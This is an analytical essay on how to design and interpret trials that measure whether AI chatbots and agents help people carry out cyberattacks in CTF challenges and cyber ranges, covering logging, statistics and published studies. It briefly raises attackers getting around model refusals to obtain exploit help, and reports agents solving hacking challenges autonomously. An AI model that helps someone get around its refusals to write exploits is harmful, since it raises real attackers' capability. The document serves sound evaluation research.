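In an uplift experiment, an analyst who expects AI to help might see the same command history and credit the chatbot. The analyst can use the chat log to confirm or rule out the chatbot's help, and also to find dead ends in the conversation.

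Whether the first student was in a dead end depends on how narrowly researchers define a line of attack. The program and the file were both right, so "crack the ZIP file with this program" led to success, but "guess every combination of characters" may have been hopeless in the time available. Researchers have to choose a definition before they count dead ends, or they can make the number almost as large or small as they like.

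The second student's case shows why a minimum duration is also useful. Software that counted only attempts might flag the six requests for help, even though they took less than half a minute.

### Checking the inference

To confirm a dead end, researchers have to establish what the participant was trying to do and whether it could have worked. Participants can usually explain what they were trying to do, but while they are in a dead end they don't yet know that their approach can't work.

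Švábenský and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations for trainees' mistakes are unconfirmed, and propose interviews and think-aloud protocols. Interviews are easier to fit into a trial because they can happen after the session. The interviewer can play back the screen video from just before a pause and ask, "What were you trying to do here?" rather than whether the participant was stuck, which suggests an answer. The interview should happen on the same day, because people who have since learned the solution may remember their earlier attempts as more sensible than they were.

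Thinking aloud captures people's intentions at the time, but only for the separate group suggested earlier. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) used a lighter method. The professionals had a `log` command to save short, timestamped notes from the terminal, and were asked to record, among other things, why they were pursuing a particular target. Notes like these could show when a person changed their mind without changing tools, though a busy or frustrated person may stop writing them. Background software also recorded the screen, active windows, command history and network connections.

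A known solution path helps show where a student struggled. In their 2021 study of progress graphs, Švábenský and colleagues also asked instructors to identify these problem areas. With the path in front of them, 10 of 15 instructors correctly identified at least one problem area for one exercise, and 6 of 7 did for the other. Three instructors said that without the full assignment, they found it hard to distinguish a misunderstood concept from trouble with a tool's syntax.

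If a participant tries something outside the expected solution path, a researcher can repeat it in a fresh sandbox to see whether it could help solve the challenge. This takes time, but it keeps researchers from mistaking an unusual method that works for a dead end.

Researchers can then use screen video to check the software. *A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense* (2025) describes a CTF experiment that used video this way, alongside automatic records of keystrokes, terminal contents and web browsing. Two reviewers could check for dead ends in the same way as for pasted commands, without seeing the software's results. Their sample has to include periods that the software didn't flag, or they would find its false alarms but not the dead ends it missed.

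Here too, researchers should calculate the software's errors separately for each group. For example, if each group has 100 dead ends and the software produces no false alarms, it might find 80 in the control group but only 50 in the AI group, because more of the AI group's failures happen inside scripts, where the software can't detect them. The AI system would then appear to have prevented more than a third of the dead ends, even though both groups had the same number.

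## At which stages have trials found that AI helps?

Meta ran an early experiment that timed hackers stage by stage. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes how 62 Meta employees attacked machines on Hack The Box, a commercial hacking platform, for one hour without AI and one hour with Llama 3 405B, a large Meta model. Half the volunteers were experts in offensive security. The other half, whom the researchers call novices, had technical backgrounds but weren't security experts.

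Each attack had four phases: surveying the network, finding a vulnerability, exploiting it to get in, and gaining higher privileges on the machine. In the first hour, participants could use search engines. In the second hour, they attacked a different target of similar difficulty, and the researchers encouraged them to ask a chatbot running Llama. The researchers counted the phases each person completed and measured how long people took to get from one phase to the next.

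| | Phases completed with AI | Time per phase with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 22% more | 9 min 12 s less |
| Experts | 6% fewer | 1 min 44 s less |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice completed all four phases in either hour. Wan and colleagues add that the phases on which novices got faster would not have taken them much longer without AI. AI may therefore have helped with the easier phases of the attack. One expert found the model good at weighing up possible next steps but poor at naming a specific exploit to try.

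Everyone did the unaided hour first, which makes all of these numbers hard to trust. Any benefit from that hour's practice counts in the AI's favour. Other problems worked against the AI. When sessions ran late, the AI hour ran into people's meetings and they had to rush. Some participants also hesitated to interrupt Llama during a long reply because they wanted the observers to have the complete output. In one exchange that the researchers reproduce, the reply took 37 seconds, so someone who asked 20 such questions and waited for every answer would have spent about 12 minutes of the hour waiting. These biases may roughly cancel out, or one may be much larger than the rest.

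Randomising the order would spread the benefit of practice over both conditions. But half of the participants would then use AI first, and what they learned from it would help them in the unaided hour, making AI look less useful than it is. Separate groups avoid both problems but need more participants, because people differ in skill and comparing them with themselves would remove much of that variation.

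### RAND's trial

RAND, an American non-profit research institute, ran a larger trial for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 people challenges in network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half worked without AI, and the other half had AI tools with models including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers analysed novices and technical participants separately.

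Three of the tasks were attack chains, which are complete attacks divided into a series of questions. Uplift in completing a whole chain was generally not statistically significant in any skill tier. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI, so a difference in completion rates would have been hard to detect there. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants.

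The trial leaves it uncertain whether AI helps novices more than technical participants. RAND's online summary doesn't give the size of each tier, so the margins of error here are rough estimates that assume 40 people with AI and 40 without in each tier. If 38% of the novices with AI and 20% of those without it completed the chain, the margin of error on the 18-point difference would be about 19 points, so the true uplift could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 37 points. The 13-point gap between the novices' uplift and the technical participants' 5-point uplift would have a margin of nearly 29 points.

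Aguirre and colleagues call the novices' larger gains on the opening questions "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to carry on, rather than making them better at every task. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a case study of a novice who worked on CTF challenges with an AI agent. It credits the agent with lowering the barriers to entry by giving the novice a structured way to begin. Because the case study has no control group, it can only illustrate onboarding uplift, not measure it.

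However, gains can look concentrated in the early stages even if AI helps equally at every stage. Suppose a control group and an AI group, each of 1,000 people, must answer four questions in order, and 40% of the control participants who reach a question answer it. The table shows how many people in each group would answer each question if AI raised that rate to 50% on every question, or on the first question only.

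| Question | Control group | AI helps on every question | AI helps on the first only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 160 | 250 | 200 |
| 3 | 64 | 125 | 80 |
| 4 | 26 | 63 | 32 |

In the third column, AI helps just as much on the last question as on the first, but the AI group's lead shrinks from 10 percentage points to less than 4 because fewer people are left to help. Ratios better distinguish AI helping on every question from AI helping only on the first. The ratio of the AI group's correct answers to the control group's rises from 1.25 on the first question to about 2.4 on the last if AI helps on every question, but stays at about 1.25 if AI helps only on the first.

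RAND's summary doesn't specify whether the gains on the first questions were largest in percentage points or as ratios. With groups as small as RAND's, the ratio on the last question would be nearly useless because it would compare about five people with two. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that AI helped novices get started than that it didn't help them afterwards.

Model refusals may also have influenced the pattern. If models refuse to write exploits more often than to explain scans, they would give less help at the later stages, and an attacker who found a way around the refusals would get more help there than the trial suggests. Researchers could test this by counting refusals at each stage, which requires matching the chat log to the participant's progress.

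The summary doesn't specify what the researchers logged or whether the control groups could search the web. The researchers must have recorded answers and times to report results by question and by speed, but they wouldn't have needed a command log. They recommend standardising uplift benchmarks and developing tools to collect and analyse the data.

Records of real misuse suggest that AI's contribution may be moving to later stages. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026) summarises Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Two thirds of them used AI to prepare attacks, for example by developing malware. But the use of AI to find accounts inside already breached networks increased by 8.9% over the year, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. These figures reflect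 what attackers asked for, and there is no control group to show what they would have managed without AI. They also cover only attackers whom Anthropic caught and had enough detail to assess. Even so, they are a reason not to ignore the later stages because of RAND's result.

### The same challenges with agents

By the time RAND published the trial in May 2026, newer systems had overtaken the chatbots it tested. Sperisen and colleagues reran the challenges using Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. Two years earlier, DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) found no evidence that a language model could yet complete several phases of an attack without human intervention.

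The rerun included no novices, though, so it doesn't measure uplift directly. The researchers installed the agent themselves and stepped in when a process hung. For a novice, installing the agent may be the new first stage, and noticing that it has stopped working may be the second. Sperisen and colleagues expect that some non-technical people would still find installation daunting, although a chatbot can help with it. A trial could test this by starting the clock before participants install anything and recording each time they restart or redirect the agent.

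The researchers also saw one model use another model's earlier progress on the same target, which saved time and money. They treat this as a warning about systems that a defender has only partly repaired after an attack. Experiments face a similar risk, because a participant whose sandbox still has a previous participant's files or open connections may skip two stages, and this will look like skill in the log. Each participant therefore needs a freshly built sandbox, and software should compare it with a clean copy before the session starts.

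Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests should include defenders who detect the attack and respond. Harder targets without defenders may not stay hard for long. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that two OpenAI models then broke into a simulated company network that had stronger defences and no planted route for an attacker to follow. Without a planted route, researchers have no designer's list of stages to score people against and must rely on general labels such as ATT&CK's tactics.

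### Why the times of finishers mislead

Aguirre and colleagues also compared speed. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. The researchers caution that the result was not statistically significant. Even with many more participants, comparing only the people who finished could give the wrong answer.

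Comparing finishers' average times can make AI appear to slow people down even when it helps them. Suppose each group has 100 people and an eight-hour limit. In the control group, 20 people finish, each in two hours. In the AI group, 20 equally strong people finish in one hour each, and another 20, who would have failed without AI, finish in five. AI has halved the strong participants' time and doubled the number of finishers, yet the finishers' average time is three hours in the AI group and two in the control group.

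Something like this may have happened in NeuroGrid, a 72-hour competition on Hack The Box with 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports that 73% of the 120 teams with AI agents completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 teams without AI. Among all teams that solved challenges, those with AI were slightly slower on average, but among the top teams, those with AI were several times faster. This is what one would expect if AI sped up strong teams and also enabled slower teams to solve challenges they would otherwise have failed.

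Other explanations are possible because the teams weren't randomly assigned. Teams that entered with an AI agent may have differed from the others in experience or in how seriously they took the competition. The same caution applies to another result, which resembles RAND's. The AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human teams overall, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%.

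The simplest remedy is to include everyone. Researchers can count each person who didn't finish as having taken the full eight hours, and then compare the averages:

```
control group = (20 × 2 + 80 × 8) / 100          = 6.8 hours
AI group      = (20 × 1 + 20 × 5 + 60 × 8) / 100 = 6.0 hours
```

Statisticians call this the restricted mean survival time, a term from medical research, where the time measured is often the time until death. In the example, AI saves people an average of 48 minutes within the eight-hour limit. This isn't an estimate of how much time it would save an attacker with no limit, because the calculation treats everyone still working after eight hours the same, though some might have needed only ten more minutes and others might never have finished.

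The result also depends on the time limit. If the session had ended after four hours, the averages would have been 3.6 and 3.4 hours, a saving of only 12 minutes. Researchers should set the limit before the trial and also plot the share of each group that has finished over time. After 90 minutes, the AI group in the example has 20 finishers and the control group has none. After three hours both have 20, and after five hours the AI group has 40. A single measure of relative speed that assumes a constant advantage, such as the usual hazard ratio, would hide this pattern. Median times could not be compared either, because fewer than half of each group finished.

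Standard survival methods assume that people who leave early would have gone on to finish at the same rate as those who stayed. That is reasonable for someone who left because of a power cut, but not for someone who gave up. If AI motivates people to continue, as Aguirre and colleagues suggest, more of the control group will give up, so these methods will make the control group look better than it was. Researchers should record why each person left and, in the main analysis, count those who gave up as not having finished by the time limit.

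The same approach works for stages if the clock runs from the start of the session. Every participant then has a time for reaching the second machine, for example, and anyone who never reached it gets the full eight hours. Meta's researchers instead timed each phase from when a participant began it. They kept unfinished phases in the total, which is better than dropping them. But they counted a phase begun five minutes before the end as not completed within 30 minutes, although the participant never had 30 minutes. This method can penalise people who move quickly through the early phases, because they are more likely to begin another one late in the hour.

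### When different people reach the later stages

Measuring everyone from the start shows whether AI gets more people to a stage, and how soon, but not whether it helps them once they are there. In the first section's example, with 40 people per group, 10 people in the control group got past the scan, and 8 of them broke into the first machine. In the AI group, 30 got past the scan, and 15 of them broke in.

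If AI didn't prevent anyone from getting past the scan, about 10 of the 30 people in the AI group would have got past it anyway. They are the right people to compare with the control group's 10, but nobody knows which 10 they are. They may all have broken in, or the 15 break-ins may all have come from the other 20 people. Their success rate with AI could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 100%, compared with 80% without it. A more detailed command log wouldn't narrow this range much, because it records what people did with AI, not what they would have done without it.

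To test whether AI helps at a particular stage, researchers can start everyone at that stage. For the break-in, for example, they can give all participants the scan results and randomly assign half of them to use AI. This fits Aguirre and colleagues' recommendation that researchers concentrate on bottleneck tasks, where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. However, participants who didn't do the scan themselves may understand the network less well, which could make the break-in artificially hard.

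A trial could also give participants a fixed time for each stage, such as 30 minutes, after which everyone receives the solution and moves on. Everyone then attempts every stage for the same length of time, so the groups remain comparable throughout. But this is not much like a real attack, where nobody supplies the solutions, and it can't show how many people would complete the whole chain. Measuring both performance at each stage and completion of the whole chain requires some participants who work through the chain on their own and others who receive the solutions.

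### Why counting commands exaggerates the evidence

Suppose an agent runs 200 commands for someone in the AI group and 20 fail, while someone in the control group types 20 commands and 5 fail. The AI participant has a lower failure rate, 10% against 25%, but four times as many failures. A researcher could use these numbers to argue that AI helped or that it didn't, and neither the rate nor the count shows who was closer to the flag.

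It is safer to compare events that mean the same thing regardless of who or what caused them, such as the first successful login on a target machine, the first command that runs with administrator rights, and the moment the server delivers the flag file. Logs on the target machines can record these events whether the participant typed the commands, pasted them or left them to an agent.

Command logs also tempt researchers to treat every command as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose 40 participants enter 100 commands each. The log has 4,000 records, but the trial assigned only 40 people, and each person's commands resemble one another because they reflect the same skills and habits. A standard correction estimates how many independent commands would carry the same information:

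```
effective number = 4,000 / (1 + (100 − 1) × 0.1) = 367
```

Here 100 is the number of commands per person. The 0.1 means that a tenth of the variation in whether commands fail comes from differences between people, and the rest from differences between commands by the same person. Even at 0.1, 4,000 records are equivalent to only 367 independent ones. An analyst who treated all 4,000 as independent would report a margin of error less than a third of the correct size. The easiest remedy is to calculate one number for each person, such as the minutes spent on failed logins, and compare the two groups of 20 numbers.

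### Too many measures

Command logs make it easy to compare many outcomes. A trial with four stages, three measures per stage (such as completion, time and failed attempts) and two skill tiers has 24 comparisons between the AI and control groups. If AI had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 71% chance that at least one passed the 5% threshold for significance. Researchers might then report a chance result, such as that AI helps technical participants avoid failed attempts at privilege escalation, and offer a plausible explanation for it.

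The best protection is to name one main measure before the trial, such as the share of participants who reach the second machine within eight hours. Researchers can then apply a correction, such as Holm's method, to the other measures. Holm's method sorts the 24 results by p-value. A low p-value means that a difference so large would be unlikely by chance. The lowest p-value must be below 0.05 / 24, or about 0.002. If it passes, the second lowest must be below 0.05 / 23, and so on until one fails. That result and all the remaining ones count as unproven.

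This also makes real effects harder to find. With the group sizes assumed earlier, RAND's 18-point difference among novices has a p-value of about 0.07, which misses even the ordinary threshold. That doesn't show that AI had no effect. Researchers should publish the estimate and margin of error for every measure, including the uninteresting ones, so that others can see whether the results mostly point the same way and combine them with later trials. RAND's finding about the first questions would make a good main measure for another trial, since it is specific enough to be disproved.

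### What caused the uplift?

Even a trial that avoids all these problems may not show why the AI group was faster. Suppose the AI group reached the first machine 40 minutes sooner and made 10 fewer syntax errors per person. The chatbot may also have told them which service to attack, and that advice, rather than the drop in errors, may have saved nearly all of the time. Checking whether people with fewer errors were faster doesn't show how much time the drop in errors saved, because skilled people tend to make fewer errors and also to be faster for other reasons.

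An analyst can at least use the log to estimate how much the errors could matter. If control participants usually took 20 seconds to correct a syntax error, avoiding 10 errors would save 3 minutes and 20 seconds, leaving more than 36 of the 40 minutes unexplained. The estimate is rough, because a beginner can also take an error message to mean that a good idea was wrong and try something else. To find such cases, the analyst would have to check what people did after each error.

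To test more firmly whether correct syntax explains the uplift, researchers could randomly assign some participants to a third group that gets a program to correct syntax errors but no advice about what to attack. They could start with the error checker that Švábenský and colleagues built for trainees. If this group is nearly as fast as the AI group, correct syntax explains most of the uplift. If it is no faster than the control group, correct syntax is not enough by itself.

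Syntax may still matter, but a correct command is of little use to someone attacking the wrong service, so the two kinds of help may work only in combination. To test this, researchers need four groups: one with help on syntax, one with advice on what to attack, one with both and one with neither. If they divided RAND's 157 participants this way, each group would have about 39 people. On the same assumptions as before, a difference of 18 percentage points between any two groups would still be within the margin of error.

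## What do chat logs show about how people hack with AI?

Completion rates and finishing times can show that people got further with AI, but not what they asked it to do or how carefully they checked its answers. The most detailed evidence on this comes from the live 24-hour CTF mentioned earlier, held at William & Mary, an American university. Researchers there and at IBM built CTFriend, a chat assistant that stored every conversation, and report the results in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*.

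Forty-one of the 95 competitors joined the study, and 38 of them produced 168 chat logs containing 2,299 messages. Most were undergraduates, and 17 had never entered a CTF. The organisers wrote all 17 challenges for the event, so the AI models were unlikely to have seen the solutions. Participants could choose from three of Anthropic's Claude models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5). CTFriend could search a library of CTF material and suggest commands, but participants ran the commands on their own machines and submitted the flags themselves.

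### Labelling the conversations

One person labelled all the logs. They first read randomly chosen logs until 50 participant turns in a row needed no new label, then refined the definitions on 40 logs and finalised the list before labelling the full set. The work took more than 170 hours and produced 9,312 labels of 72 kinds. Some describe a single message, such as a reply that suggests a command, and others describe a whole task, such as whether it succeeded.

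Three weeks later, the coder labelled 50 of the logs again without seeing the earlier labels. Across both rounds, 74% of the labels that the findings rely on had a match in the other round. That is fairly consistent for judgments such as whether a prompt was good or poor. But the researchers acknowledge that consistent labels aren't necessarily correct. A coder who mistakes an expert's terse prompts for careless ones will probably do so again three weeks later, so a second coder would have been a better check.

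The coder didn't know the study's hypotheses but could see how each conversation ended, and a prompt that led nowhere can look worse in hindsight. This could have influenced one of the main findings, that people with more AI experience wrote better prompts and succeeded more often. They used deliberate prompting techniques more (66% against 23% for those with less) and completed more of their tasks (62% against 27%).

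The measure of AI experience is also a problem, because it was the number of security challenges people said they had already solved with AI. Someone who has solved a dozen is probably a better hacker as well as a better user of chatbots.

The success rates leave out tasks whose outcome the coder couldn't determine. The coder counted 212 successes, 230 failures and 221 tasks that had clearly ended but with an unclear outcome. Across all participants, the success rate is 48% without the unclear tasks, but could be anywhere from 32% to 65% with them, depending on how many succeeded. The competition's platform recorded who submitted each flag, so matching those records to the chats could settle the outcome of unclear tasks that were whole challenges.

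### Handing over the task

Before the competition, the researchers asked participants how they expected to work with the AI. The table compares their answers with how often the coder saw each way of working.

| Way of working | Participants who expected it | Times seen in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | 80% | 120 |
| Asking the AI to check a result | 63% | 30 |
| Refining a solution together | 61% | 51 |
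| Rejecting suggestions | 41% | 94 |
| Delegating a task | Not given | 398 |

Delegation was the most common way of using AI. In 210 of the 398 cases, participants handed over an entire challenge, often by pasting in its description with an instruction such as "solve this". The researchers also calculated each participant's own delegation rate, so that people with long logs wouldn't dominate the results, and the median was 38%. They conclude that people intended to collaborate but ended up delegating.

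The logs support the second half of that conclusion better than the first. The 80% is a share of people, while the 38% is the share of a typical participant's work that was delegated, so someone who delegates four tasks in ten and does the other six by trial and error has still done what they said they would.

Chat logs miss much of the trial and error because it happens in the shell. If a participant tries five usernames and then asks the chatbot about the last one, the chat log contains one question, while a command log would contain all five attempts.

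Strong and weak teams also delegated to the AI at different times. Higher-scoring teams tended to hand over whole challenges early on, perhaps to collect the easy points, and later split the harder challenges into small tasks. Lower-scoring teams started with specific questions about commands and increasingly asked what to try next. An average over the whole competition would hide this difference.

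Delegating a whole challenge makes more sense with some AI systems than with others. It would have been a much better strategy with the kind of agent that later solved all of RAND's challenges in under an hour than it was with these chatbots.

### Did people check the commands?

The researchers conclude that people typically ran the AI's commands straight away, although most participants had said that they preferred to understand a command before running it. The median time from a suggestion to the participant's message with the output was 23 seconds, which had to cover reading the reply, copying the command, running it and pasting the result back. The researchers also report that participants rejected fewer than 1% of suggested commands.

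This may well be true, but the researchers inferred it from the chats. CTFriend's database held user identities, conversations and feedback, and the study describes no command log. Pasted output is good evidence that a participant ran something, but the participant may have corrected an address or changed an option first. The 23-second median also covers only cases where participants pasted output back into the chat, so it leaves out anyone who studied a command for ten minutes and decided not to run it.

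Rejections are even harder to see, since people can ignore a chatbot's suggestion without telling it. If Tomas notices that a suggested command targets the wrong machine and types his own instead, the chat log won't show that he rejected the suggestion.

The figure of under 1% is also puzzling, because the study's list of labels has at least 23 rejections and at most 520 replies with commands or code, a rate of more than 4%. The researchers probably reported the median participant's rate here too, which would be zero if more than half of the participants never openly rejected anything, however often the others did.

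With a command log, researchers could count how many of the AI's suggested commands participants ran unchanged, edited or never used. They would still have to judge whether a quick decision was careless, because an experienced player can check a familiar scan command in two seconds.

### Asking again and getting stuck

Members of the weakest teams often asked the AI to solve the same challenge again. Of their requests to solve a whole challenge, 23% were followed immediately by another. The researchers compare this to playing a slot machine, where an occasional win for little effort keeps people playing. These participants usually asked again in the same conversation, where the AI's earlier wrong answers could influence the next one. Asking several times can be reasonable if the user starts afresh each time and compares the answers.

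The study reports a 13% success rate for these repeated requests, compared with 27% for novices' tasks overall. Its appendix, however, defines the 13% as the share that failed, which would reverse the finding. A 13% success rate is more plausible, because people mostly ask again when the first answer was wrong, but the researchers need to clear this up before anyone relies on the number. Even if 13% is the success rate, it doesn't show that asking again was a mistake, because people repeat requests on challenges they find hard and would be expected to succeed less often on them.

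The person who wrote the challenges also read six of the participants' logs and described how people got stuck. A participant gives the AI too little information, and the AI chooses an approach that can't work. The participant runs the first command, pastes in the output, and carries out the next step the AI suggests, without either of them questioning the approach. The coder found 949 replies in which the AI offered unrequested next steps. When participants simply approved such a step, they took a median of 14 seconds.

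The researchers attribute this pattern to people with little CTF knowledge. The evidence for that is thin, since the six logs came from teams with intermediate or high scores. One high-scoring team told the AI that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose, a clue that the AI couldn't have found without seeing the server. A weaker team, by contrast, pasted in its output with little comment.

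It is also hard to tell from chats alone whether people recognised progress. The coder found 30 occasions when the AI produced a nearly correct flag or nearly correct instructions. The participant noticed in 5 cases and missed it in 4, and the coder couldn't tell in the other 21.

No group worked without AI, so the study can't show whether the chatbot led people into dead ends they would otherwise have avoided. The 54 competitors outside the study can't serve as a control group because the researchers didn't choose participants at random.

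### Learning from the AI

Some beginners used CTFriend more like a tutor. One participant with no experience in any CTF subject repeatedly asked about unfamiliar ideas, then used the answers to give the AI better tasks. They solved several challenges and had the second-highest score among players with no experience. Afterwards, they said that some of those challenges would have been impossible without the AI, and that the hardest part was not knowing what to ask.

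The log shows that the questions came before the solutions, but not that the participant could now solve a similar challenge alone. The researchers cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which AI hints helped programming students fix errors, but the benefit disappeared when the hints stopped. This matters more for teachers than for people who assess the risk of attacks, because an attacker can keep using the chatbot.

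*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* followed a computer science student for almost a year. She had about six years of experience in running and engineering computer systems, but none in hacking. Using an agent framework called CAI, she practised on beginners' challenges and then tried five from a national competition in Austria. The study compares her results with survey responses from 29 people who had tried that competition's challenges the year before. Here, an "attempt" is a strategy that someone carried out without success.

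| Challenge | Her hours | Others' average hours | Her attempts | Others' average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorpoFeed | 7 | 1.8 | 19 | 4.4 |
| Cyber-Gateway | 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Nokia | 1 | 2.3 | 5 | 2.7 |
| KDF_Dream (she didn't solve it) | 10 | 3.3 | 20 | 2.3 |
| 60-seconds-to-flag | 4 | 7.7 | 10 | 5.0 |

She solved four of the five challenges, which is impressive for a beginner. She made roughly two to nine times as many attempts as the others, averaging 12 to 30 minutes each. The study suggests that an agent lets learners explore many strategies quickly, but someone who tried whatever the agent proposed next would produce the same numbers. To tell which happened, researchers would have to read the agent's log and count how many of the 20 attempts at KDF_Dream were different ideas.

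The comparison with the other players is weak. Between 4 and 18 of them had tried each challenge. They reported their times and attempts from memory, while she kept notes as she went, and people who take notes will remember more failures. About two thirds of the respondents had also used AI for penetration testing (authorised hacking to find weaknesses), so they aren't a control group without AI.

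The participant is one of the study's two authors, and the other author supervised her thesis. Although they kept tool logs and field notes, their conclusions about learning come mainly from a questionnaire she answered at the end. She thought she could now do beginner tasks without help. Giving her a few new tasks without the agent would have tested this.

### Labels from a language model

A language model can also label chat logs. In *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labeled 48 dialogues from a 2025 competition whose rules required the use of AI. It assigned each dialogue a style and one of four tiers, based on how much the person controlled the work. Among the styles, a solution seeker mainly asks for answers, a strategic collaborator plans the work with the AI, and a technical partner works through the details with it.

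| Tier | Solution seeker | Strategic collaborator | Technical partner | Average exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-dependent (the AI leads) | 29 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| AI-assisted (the person directs but relies on the AI) | 10 | 0 | 1 | 8.1 |
| Collaborative (they reason together) | 0 | 5 | 2 | 10.3 |
| Independent (the person plans) | 0 | 1 | 0 | Not given |

The model also identified 34 dialogues in which people added useful context, 19 in which they checked results and 18 in which they broke the task into parts. It identified what the study calls blind iteration in 26 dialogues, and this was especially common in the AI-dependent tier.

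To test the labels, two people reviewed 15 of the dialogues together and agreed with the model on 12. With so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could be from about 52% to 96%. If it is 80%, around 10 of the 48 dialogues have a wrong label, which is more than the 8 in the collaborative and independent tiers combined. The three disagreements were between neighbouring categories, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact counts. The two people were also judging labels the model had already assigned, and it is easier to accept a plausible label than to choose the same one unprompted.

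The study finds that tier and style are closely connected. This is partly a result of the labelling, because both labels describe who leads the work and the same model assigned both after reading the same dialogue. If the AI leads, the person almost has to be seeking solutions.

The short AI-dependent dialogues are the hardest to interpret because they average fewer than two exchanges and contain little evidence of what the person was thinking. Some people may have pasted in an easy challenge, received the right answer and stopped. Others may have worked out the solution beforehand and asked only for a script. Teams also had to show that they had obtained their flags with AI's help, which would have made people look more dependent than they were. Participants in an uplift experiment would usually be free to ignore the AI, so the logs might contain fewer of these dialogues.

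### Agents on the same challenges

During the William & Mary competition, the researchers also ran four agents on the same 17 challenges, each with the three Claude models that participants could use. The best combination of agent and model solved 12 challenges in about four hours of running time, for less than $100 in fees. Its score would have placed second among the human teams. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* concludes that people's prompts, rather than the model's reasoning, often held the human teams back.

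That is one explanation, but the agents also had better access to the challenges. They could run commands and read all the output, while the chatbot received only what someone pasted in. The software around the model made a large difference even without a person involved. When all four agents used Sonnet 4.5, they solved 12, 11, 7 and 3 challenges. A trial could separate the two explanations by giving some participants a chatbot and others the same model with permission to run commands. If the second group did much better with equally poor prompts, copying and pasting would be the bottleneck.

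The agents also had up to three attempts at each challenge, and the result for one agent, Claude Code, came from the best of six versions of its instructions. In the competition with the labelled dialogues, the 17 teams that used chats solved an average of 2.7 challenges, compared with 5.5 for two teams that used agents and 7.7 for three that used both. But the teams chose their own methods, and *AI In Cybersecurity Education* warns that those that used agents may have been more experienced.

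The William & Mary researchers report that agents beat human teams in every category except reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), where they put the agents 10.47 percentage points behind. But they got that number by adding up the differences on three challenges, and the average difference is only 3.5 points. The average also includes the weakest models. The two best combinations each solved two of the three challenges, while only about 20% of human teams solved a typical one. So the results don't show that people are better at reverse engineering than a good agent.

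The person who wrote the challenges compared the participants' logs with nine agent logs and found that people and agents got stuck in the same way. On a programming challenge, Claude Code wrote a solution that failed, then kept rewriting the same logic in different words until it ran out of time. On a challenge involving an unknown device's software, one human team added its own knowledge to the prompts and got further than any agent. When that team pasted in the programming challenge without adding anything, it did no better than the agents.

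These nine logs come from three challenges that all three examined agents had failed. They can show how agents get stuck, but not how often, or how a successful agent's method differs from a successful person's. In an uplift experiment, researchers should choose logs from both successes and failures, using the same selection rule for people and agents.

In another case, an agent had to examine a program with a graphical window, but its machine had no display, and it used up its budget trying to make the program run. The agent's developers later let a person with reverse engineering experience help. This person told the agent to study the code without running it, gave it a file that a firewall had blocked, and suggested looking at more of the code. The agent then solved the challenge. With this kind of help, it solved two of the five challenges it had failed, which would have put it in first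 place. But the helpers already knew which challenges the agent had failed, and nobody tested how well they would have done without the agent.

### What each kind of trace leaves out

An agent's trace normally contains every command, its output and the agent's stated reason for the next step, whereas a person's chat log contains only the part of the work that the person chose to discuss. If a trial compares the two directly, the agent will appear to make more mistakes, because all of its failed commands are in the record and most of the person's are not.

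But an agent's trace can leave out human work that shaped the run. Someone who reads only the best of six runs doesn't see what the researchers learned from the other five. Even a run meant to be autonomous may contain a person's ideas. In one submission described by *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, a person had told the agent which weaknesses to attack and how. The organisers could rule out the submission because the hint was in the trace. If the hint had been in the agent's settings instead, the organisers would have needed to see those too.

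Commands and their times can also mean different things for people and agents, even when both use the same recorded machine. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* tested both in this setup on a university network of about 8,000 machines. Ten professionals reported weaknesses throughout their allotted time. One agent, Codex, declared itself finished in under 20 minutes, and another did so in just under two hours. Because these agents chose to stop, researchers shouldn't treat their times as censored, as they would for a person who was still working at the limit.

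The most successful agent, ARTEMIS, ran up to eight helper agents at once. If researchers merged the helpers' commands into one list, commands from unrelated lines of attack would appear next to each other. Measures such as the gap between commands or the longest run with one tool would mean very little, so each helper needs its own trace.

For the professionals, the researchers measured active time from typing and found no correlation with success. Screen recordings helped explain this by showing that some people started a scan and came back later for the results. The highest-scoring professional had also done a lot of reconnaissance before receiving the recorded machine, so the recording starts partway through the attack and makes it look faster than it was.

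## Can logs show that someone used AI without permission?

Members of a control group who secretly use AI make the AI system under test look less useful than it is. Suppose 20% of people can complete a challenge without AI and 40% can complete it with AI, a true gain of 20 percentage points. If 30% of the control group secretly uses AI and benefits as much as the AI group does, the trial will measure a smaller gain:

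```
control group = 0.70 × 20% + 0.30 × 40% = 26%
measured gain = 40% − 26%               = 14 points
```

To detect a gain of 14 points, the trial would also need about twice as many participants as for a gain of 20.

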